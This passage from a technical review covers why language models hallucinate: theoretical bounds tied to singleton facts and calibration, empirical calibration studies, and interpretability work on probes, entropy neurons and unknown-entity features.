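A calibrated model has to reserve about the same share of its probability, 20 per cent, for statements outside its training data. It can't tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

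hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · F/H − 7/√n

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear once, divided by the number of training documents, n. F is the number of true statements, and H is the number of plausible false ones. To measure miscalibration, Kalai and Vempala group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then compare the model's probabilities with the average probability of those statements in real text.

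The bound is useful only if false statements vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is 300/364 = 0.82, which is larger than most plausible monofact rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a version that works better for such questions and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

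Here N is the number of training examples and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, a model must get at least 18 per cent of birthdays wrong. With 1 million examples, the bound falls to about 8 per cent because the third term is larger. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

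The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If half the people appear once and the other half nine times, the rate is 10 per cent. The bound uses singletons to estimate how often a question will concern somebody who never appeared in training. It doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons themselves wrong. Real models may also fail to learn facts that appear only once, which would add more errors.

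The 2025 proof compares generating answers with classifying them as valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate as a classifier, apart from small corrections and miscalibration. Suppose a model gives all 365 dates equal probability of being a stranger's birthday. As a classifier, it would reject every date, so it would be wrong half the time on a test with equal numbers of true and false statements. The bound then implies that close to 100 per cent of the birthdays it generates are wrong, and the actual figure is 364 out of 365.

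Pretraining tends to produce the kind of calibration used in this theorem. Suppose that statements above the probability threshold make up 70 per cent of the training text, but the model gives them a total probability of 80 per cent. Scaling their probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should correct the mismatch if the model is flexible enough. This condition applies at only one threshold, so it is much weaker than a low expected calibration error.

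These errors differ from those in the biography experiment. A calibrated model that spreads its probability over 365 dates is uncertain and will usually be wrong if it has to name one. Zucchet and colleagues' model instead concentrates its probability on wrong attributes. High entropy would reveal the first kind of error but not the second. The theory also does not predict the second kind in their setup. Each person appears about 32 times, so the singleton rate is practically zero, and people absent from the training data are outside the distribution over which the theory measures calibration.

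### Assumptions and objections

The theory assumes that the training data contains only true statements and that the facts follow no pattern. Real facts are often partly predictable, for example when a name suggests a country, so a model could guess some of them correctly. The 2025 version also assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. According to that version, false training text or unfamiliar questions would lead to more errors.

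Kalai and Vempala's framework also defines truth narrowly. Das and Srivastava (2026) point out in *Innovation* that a statement is a fact in this framework only if the source of the training text could produce it. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a hallucination.

Das and Srivastava also question whether calibration is the real cause of hallucination. They use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that, under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. For example, if the monofact rate is 20 per cent and miscalibration is 30 per cent, the original bound is negative and rules nothing out. But a model that still gives substantial probability to unseen statements will almost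 certainly produce false ones. Miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it moves probability away from unseen statements.

Without an additional assumption about the probabilities of unseen facts, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training data grows, which leaves open the possibility that a large enough dataset would eliminate hallucination. Das and Srivastava derive bounds that do not weaken in this way. More data can still help by reducing how often the model has to go beyond what it was trained on.

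*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* tested the relationship with simple models that predict each item in a film record from the previous item alone. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to 50 per cent. Miscalibration also rose, so a hallucination rate that rises about half as fast as the monofact rate is consistent with the bound. The exact relationship varied between types of model and dataset, so the formula is poor at predicting a particular model's error rate.

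The same study deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. Repeating as little as 5 per cent of them cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This does not imply that miscalibration is useful in general, because repetition moves probability towards true statements in the training data, while overconfidence about people who were not in that data moves it towards arbitrary answers.

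Kalai and Vempala argue that hallucination is avoidable. A model that looked up known answers and replied "I don't know" to everything else would make no factual errors, but it would be a badly calibrated predictor of ordinary text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that developers rarely encourage models to admit uncertainty after pretraining because most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten benchmarks it examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for saying "I don't know".

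The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average if it answered, so it should abstain. But this works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. A model that assigns a probability of 0.95 to the wrong university for an unfamiliar person would still answer.

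### Confidence on real facts

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) measured calibration on 7,731 real facts covering 60 relations, using 21 models that predict the next token and 8 that fill in masked words. For each fact, the model assigns a probability to the same sentence completed with each possible answer. The model's confidence is the highest of these probabilities after they are rescaled to add up to 1.

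They also tried five wordings of each sentence. Their best measure adds up the confidences from the wordings that gave the chosen answer, then divides by five. If three wordings give "Lima" with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the other two give "Quito", the confidence in "Lima" is 2.4/5 = 0.48. The table shows the results for the OPT family. The adaptive calibration error is like the expected calibration error but puts the same number of answers in each bin.

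| Parameters | Accuracy | Calibration error, one wording | Calibration error, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.116 |
| 350 million | 19.0% | 0.265 | 0.098 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.0% | 0.207 | 0.056 |
| 6.7 billion | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.024 |

Most models were overconfident when tested with one wording. Larger models in the same family usually had lower calibration errors, but Kissling and colleagues suspect that this comes mainly from higher accuracy. The OPT results support this explanation. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Average confidence would then be about 0.46 in the smallest OPT model and 0.58 in the largest, a rise of 13 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 27 points. On that assumption, the largest model has a lower error because it is right more often, not because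 it is more cautious.

Several wordings help because a model may be confident in one sentence but choose a different answer when the wording changes.

Calibration also depends on how researchers score the answers. Averaging the log probabilities of a sentence's tokens, instead of adding them, lowered the calibration error but also reduced accuracy. For models under 1 billion parameters, adding more wrong options also lowered the calibration error. These choices make it hard to compare the results with OpenAI's chart for GPT-4, where the answers were the letters A to D. The dataset is also skewed towards facts common enough to appear in pretraining data, so it does not measure confidence about people who don't appear there.

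### Does entropy distinguish seen from unseen text?

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) asked seven models to classify sentences from medical abstracts as a direct causal claim, a conditional causal claim, a correlation or none of these. Some sentences came from abstracts in The Pile, a public training dataset, and others came from newer abstracts. In the four models with no instruction tuning, all trained on The Pile, average entropy was between 1.32 and 1.35 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. Entropy was high for both old and new sentences, and accuracy hardly differed between them.

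This is weak evidence that entropy can't reveal memorised facts. The models had to classify a sentence in the prompt, not recall anything from training. Their accuracy was at or below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so entropy could have been high because they couldn't do the task, even for sentences they had memorised. Some sentences may also have appeared too rarely to be memorised. The differences in entropy between old and new sentences were small, but they were statistically significant in two of the four models. Zucchet and colleagues tested recall directly and found lower entropy for familiar people.

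The four models had fairly low calibration errors, between 0.07 and 0.15, because their confidence was about as low as their accuracy.

### Model size, exposures and checkpoints

The evidence on model size is mixed because the tests differ. Larger models are generally better calibrated on relational facts, but Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues found almost the same entropy in three Pythia models ranging from 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. None of the three could do the task, so this result does not show how size affects uncertainty about facts. Neither study controlled how often the models had seen each fact.

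Zucchet and colleagues provide the most direct measurements across training checkpoints. They recorded a model's entropy and confidence for both people in its training data and people it had not seen, but the model was small and trained only on synthetic biographies. Kim and colleagues found that the entropy of next-token predictions fell during OLMo's pretraining. This could reflect better prediction of ordinary text, so it does not show whether confidence about facts became more accurate.

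The effect of the number of exposures is even less clear. Zucchet and colleagues compared people the model had never been exposed to with people it had been exposed to about 32 times, but did not test numbers in between. Chang and colleagues measured the log probability of the right answer after successive exposures, but a low value could mean either that the model was uncertain or that it was confident in a wrong answer. Neither experiment shows whether confidence and accuracy rise together after the first, fifth or twentieth exposure to a fact.

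Further training can raise confidence without improving accuracy. The Dolly models in Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues' test are Pythia models with additional training on instructions. The 7-billion-parameter Dolly model had lower entropy than its Pythia base (0.91 nats, down from 1.32) and higher calibration error (0.36, up from 0.13), but was slightly less accurate (24 per cent, down from 25). Calibration error rose even more in the larger version.

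That was instruction tuning on a classification task, so the result may not hold for continued pretraining on new facts. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their model on new people, they reported loss and accuracy for the original population, but not output entropy. After its recall collapsed, the model could therefore have been either uncertain about the people it had forgotten or confident in wrong answers about them.

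## Does the network carry an internal signal of not knowing?

A model may process an unfamiliar person's name differently from a familiar one, even when it gives a probability of 0.9 to one university for that person. Its hidden states would then contain a signal of not knowing that its output probabilities lack. Some researchers look for this signal by training probes to predict the model's errors. Others look for parts of the network that change how confident the model is or whether it answers.

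### Directions that predict errors

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) asked nine models questions from 16 datasets covering facts, common sense, school science, arithmetic and programming. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the model's answer was right and saved the hidden state h after every layer, just before the answer. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probes described earlier instead predict an attribute itself, such as Ana Ruiz's birth city. Each probe's weights in the new study form a direction in hidden-state space, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty direction.

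The table shows each model's average over the 16 datasets, using the best layer for each dataset. The probe was not trained on any of the test questions.

| Model | Parameters | Average accuracy in predicting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 72.5% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 68.9% |
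| Mistral, [IDK]-tuned | 7 billion | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 72.3% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 14 billion | 72.0% |

Cohen and colleagues compare these results with a chance level of 50 per cent, which is the right comparison only if a model answers half of the questions correctly. The smallest Llama's best result is 85.7 per cent, on a set of factual questions called PopQA. If the model answered only one in seven correctly, a probe that always predicted an error would score just as well. Reporting only the best layer also tends to raise the figures.

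Size made little difference among the Llama models. This is weak evidence that larger models have no better internal signal, because a larger model answers different questions correctly, so its probe has a different task. The best layers for probing were usually between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network.

Cohen and colleagues also conclude that the signal improves with instruction tuning and with [IDK]-tuning, which adds an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and trains the model to use it. They base this on averages at each layer, but in the best-layer results above, only the Llama model improves.

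### One signal or many?

A direction found on one dataset usually predicted errors on that dataset but did little better than chance on most others. The directions were also nearly at right angles to each other. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model has several types of uncertainty, and suggest that inconsistency between them may contribute to false answers. In Qwen2.5, however, directions found on any of three arithmetic datasets worked on all three, and some factual datasets also shared a usable direction.

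The angles alone are poor evidence for separate signals. If two numbers in the hidden state both rise whenever the model is about to make a mistake, one probe might use only the first and another only the second. Their directions would be at right angles, although both probes detect the same thing. Training two probes on different halves of one dataset would show how much of the separation arises this way.

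The failure to transfer is better evidence, because both probes in that example would work on any dataset. But a probe can also predict errors from the type of question. If a model usually fails on questions about minor films, a probe that detects the subject of the question will do well on a dataset that includes them and fail on arithmetic. Such a probe detects which kinds of question the model often gets wrong, and may not detect whether the model has stored a particular fact.

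Cohen and colleagues also asked three models directly whether they knew each answer. The accuracy of these self-assessments correlated with the accuracy of the probes, with coefficients between 0.38 and 0.45. If each dataset counts as one data point, there are only 16 points, and correlations of this size could easily arise by chance.

### Neurons that flatten the output

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, instead studied components that affect confidence directly. Earlier researchers had identified what they called entropy neurons, which are in the last MLP layer and have large output weights but almost no direct effect on any token's score. Training penalises large weights, so these neurons probably kept theirs because they were useful in some other way.

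The explanation lies in layer normalisation (LayerNorm), a step that rescales the final vector x before the model converts it into logits:

normalised vector = (x − mean of x) / standard deviation of x

An entropy neuron makes the vector longer by adding to it in a direction that the conversion into logits almost ignores. The standard deviation rises, so LayerNorm shrinks everything else in the vector, and all the logits move closer together. Suppose that only three answers are possible and that the neuron doubles the standard deviation:

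| Logits for Lima, Quito and Bogotá | p(Lima) | p(Quito) | p(Bogotá) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.64 bits |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.20 bits |

The neuron leaves Lima in first place but makes the model less confident. Surprisal rises from 0.21 to 0.59 bits if Lima is right and falls from 3.09 to 2.03 bits if Quito is right. The neuron therefore raises surprisal a little when the model is right and lowers it by more when the model is wrong.

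Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing one neuron at its average activation and measuring how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding the LayerNorm scale at its original value. The share of the neuron's effect that depends on LayerNorm is

1 − (effect with the scale held fixed / total effect)

In GPT-2 Small, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

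They also looked for directions that have almost no influence on any logit. GPT-2 Small converts vectors of 768 numbers into logits for 50,257 tokens, and about a dozen such directions exist in those vectors. The entropy neurons wrote almost entirely into these directions. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, holding the activations of such neurons constant changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed the most probable token.

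They describe a second group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. These neurons move the output towards or away from overall token frequencies, which models tend to fall back on when they are uncertain. For facts, the no-knowledge baseline is a different distribution, based on how often people are born in each city rather than how common each word is.

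Entropy neurons could reduce the harm from confident errors about unfamiliar people, but they can't replace a wrong answer with the right one, because they don't change how the answers are ranked. To be more active when the model is likely to be wrong, they also need input from elsewhere in the network. Stolfo and colleagues found such a pattern for repeated text, where the neurons raise entropy as the model continues a sequence from earlier in the prompt. The model is copying from the prompt in that case, so the result doesn't show that the neurons respond to missing facts.

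### Entropy neurons after post-training

Instruction tuning often makes a model more confident without making it more accurate, as in the Dolly models described earlier. Du and colleagues examined whether entropy neurons could explain such changes. They took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights in each model's last MLP layer, and from these selected the ten with the least direct effect on the logits. They then compared the neurons selected before and after further training.

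| Pretrained model | Further training | Entropy neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on example replies | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Full instruction tuning | 8 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Fine-tuning on example replies | 8 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | Full instruction tuning | 9 of 10 |
| Llama 2 7B | Full instruction tuning | 9 of 10 |

The shared neurons also had nearly the same output weights and direct effects. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

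The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that further training leaves the neurons' outputs almost unchanged. How much a neuron flattens the distribution also depends on how active it is, which depends on the layers before it. The same ten neurons could be less active after instruction tuning, leaving the model more confident. Researchers could test this by running the tuned model with these neurons set to their activations in the original model and measuring how much of the change in entropy disappears.

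### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

An entropy neuron would need a signal from earlier layers to respond to an unfamiliar person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found candidates for such a signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large collection:

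h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, and its activation a is zero for most inputs. The autoencoder learns features from ordinary text, without labels for what the model knows, so the researchers must then find out what each feature responds to.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, counted it as unknown if all the answers were wrong, and discarded the rest. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. The separation score of a known-entity feature is

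share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A known-entity feature's score is the share of known entities that activate it minus the share of unknown ones, so 90 per cent and 5 per cent give a score of 0.85. For unknown-entity features, the subtraction is reversed. Features were ranked by their lowest score across the four types of entity, to find ones that work for names in general. The best were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the leading known-entity feature is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and the leading unknown-entity feature is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men". Unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

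To see whether the model uses these features, the researchers changed them in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which refuses some questions about entities it doesn't know. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states at the end of the name and at the tokens that follow the question:

new h = h + α · d

With the unknown-entity feature added, the model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. The same change also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented details about Wilson Brown.

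These additions were about twice the length of the hidden states, so they show what the direction can do more clearly than what it normally does. In a second test, which is more informative about normal operation, Ferrando and colleagues altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write in the unknown-entity direction. Refusals dropped sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

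The autoencoders learned the features from the pretrained model, before instruction tuning, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that pretraining produced the signal and later training connected it to refusals. They also report that unknown-entity features reduce later heads' attention to the name. These heads normally carry attributes to the answer, so the signal seems to affect recall as well as refusal.

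The features may detect a familiar name rather than stored facts. The two usually occur together, because famous people's names appear often and the model recalls their attributes well. The celebrities in Ou and colleagues' data would help to distinguish these explanations, since their names are familiar but their invented attributes are new to the model. A feature at the name also can't depend on later words. In "Ana Ruiz was born in", it could mark Ana Ruiz as known, but it could not indicate whether the model has stored her birth city.

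### Testing an estimator on later checkpoints

A probe or other confidence estimator that detects what a model knows should keep working after the model learns more. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) call this persistent calibration in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. They tested for it on pretraining checkpoints of two open models, Olmo 3 (the successor to OLMo, with 7 and 32 billion parameters) and Marin 8B.

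They compared three ways to estimate confidence:

- **Self-consistency** needs no training. It adds up the probabilities of the model's differently worded versions of the same answer.
- **An early-trained adapter** is a set of small LoRA matrices, trained on earlier checkpoints to rate an answer from 0 to 9. For Olmo 3, these checkpoints came 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the way through pretraining, and the tests used checkpoints from 40 per cent onwards.
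- **An oracle** is the same kind of adapter trained on the later checkpoints used in the test, but with different questions. It shows how well the method can do without having to carry over to new checkpoints.

The adapters are more flexible than linear probes because they change the computation in every layer. Their success shows that a model can learn to estimate its accuracy, but it is less direct evidence that the model already had an internal signal of it.

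Wang and colleagues mainly measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5.

### Why contrast sets exclude question difficulty

An estimator can reach a high AUC without detecting anything about the current checkpoint, because easy questions tend to stay easy throughout training and obscure ones tend to stay hard. Wang and colleagues reused an early checkpoint's confidence in its own answers for the later checkpoints, and AUC was above 0.8 for every model.

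They therefore built contrast sets, which contain only questions that one checkpoint answers correctly and another answers wrongly. Between the 40 and 100 per cent checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, 796 of 4,998 questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* changed, with 559 right answers gained and 237 lost. An estimator that judges only how difficult a question is would give it the same confidence, say 0.3, at both checkpoints, so it couldn't separate the right answer from the wrong one. The reused confidences scored exactly 0.5 on the contrast sets.

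Because exactly one of the two answers is right, Wang and colleagues rescale the confidences p₁ and p₂ before computing AUC:

new p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Two confidences of 0.8 both become 0.5. Confidences of 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.8 and 0.2.

The table shows the results for *Jeopardy!*. The last column, converted from a score that Wang and colleagues report, is the share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence. It gives equal weight to questions the model gained and questions it lost.

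| Model | Method | AUC, all questions | AUC, contrast sets | Right answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Self-consistency | 0.873 | 0.741 | 67% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Early-trained adapter | 0.871 | 0.821 | 74% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Oracle | 0.888 | 0.855 | 75% |
| Marin 8B | Self-consistency | 0.886 | 0.760 | 67% |
| Marin 8B | Early-trained adapter | 0.834 | 0.759 | 70% |
| Marin 8B | Oracle | 0.890 | 0.825 | 73% |
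| Olmo 3 32B | Self-consistency | 0.893 | 0.754 | 66% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Early-trained adapter | 0.860 | 0.757 | 70% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Oracle | 0.894 | 0.840 | 74% |

For Marin, self-consistency scores almost as high as the oracle across all questions (0.886 against 0.890) but well below it on the contrast sets (0.760 against 0.825). A method can therefore score well on a whole dataset while responding only weakly to changes in the model's knowledge.

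The contrast-set AUC still overstates how well the estimators perform, because later checkpoints are right more often. For Marin, just assigning more confidence to each later checkpoint scores 0.735, not far below self-consistency. The measure in the last column removes this advantage, and on it self-consistency identifies the right answer in about two-thirds of pairs, compared with half for guessing.

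An estimator can also do well on contrast sets without any information about the checkpoint if it knows the correct answer and recognises it. Wang and colleagues had an earlier Marin checkpoint and its adapter judge later checkpoints' answers to the *Jeopardy!* questions. The pair scored 0.843 on the contrast sets, higher than the oracle. A separate model trained to judge answers, based on Qwen3 8B, came close to the oracle for Olmo 3 7B but fell further behind for the stronger models, whose contrast sets contained more questions it couldn't answer itself.

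### Training on several checkpoints

An adapter trained on one checkpoint may rely on features that later training changes. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a single adapter on several early checkpoints at once. The table shows its AUC on the *Jeopardy!* and TriviaQA contrast sets.

| Model | TriviaQA, one checkpoint | TriviaQA, several | *Jeopardy!*, one checkpoint | *Jeopardy!*, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
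| Olmo 3 7B | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.808 | 0.821 |
| Marin 8B | 0.642 | 0.806 | 0.562 | 0.759 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.673 | 0.688 | 0.728 | 0.757 |

The gain in AUC is large only for Marin, and its explanation differs between *Jeopardy!* and TriviaQA. The share of pairs in which the right answer had the higher confidence rose from 62 to 70 per cent on *Jeopardy!* but stayed at about 61 per cent on TriviaQA. Most of the rise in AUC on TriviaQA must therefore come from later checkpoints being more confident in general.

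Oracle adapters for Olmo 3 7B also improved when one adapter was trained on several checkpoints. Most of the benefit on the balanced measure remained when the adapter ran on several checkpoints but was given answers from only one. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the different parameters than from the extra answers.

Adapters worked much better when applied to a later checkpoint than the one they were trained on than when applied to an earlier one. On TriviaQA, an adapter trained on the 10 per cent checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B had an AUC of 0.870 on the final checkpoint. One trained on the final checkpoint had an AUC of 0.885 there but only 0.671 on the 10 per cent checkpoint. Wang and colleagues suggest that features useful for judging confidence tend to persist once they form, so an early adapter can rely only on features that will probably last, while a late one may use features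 that did not exist earlier. This comparison covers all questions and uses one training run per adapter.

An adapter trained on an early checkpoint also doesn't necessarily work on later ones. Wang and colleagues trained one adapter on two checkpoints, with correct labels for the earlier one and random labels for the later one. It worked normally on the first and usually failed on the second. Many different estimators can therefore fit one checkpoint equally well, but only some also work on a later one. Transfer to a new subject was even harder. On biomedical questions, both the oracle and the early-trained adapter did poorly, and the oracle lost most of its advantage. This fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that error probes transfer badly between tasks.

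None of these studies tracks an internal signal while researchers add known synthetic facts. Cohen, Stolfo, Ferrando and their colleagues examined models only after training. Wang and colleagues followed models during training but used real questions, so they can tell that an answer changed between two checkpoints, but not which texts changed it or how often the model had seen them. These results can't show whether an internal signal for Ana Ruiz would appear after one exposure or twenty, or whether it would disappear when the model forgot her birth city.
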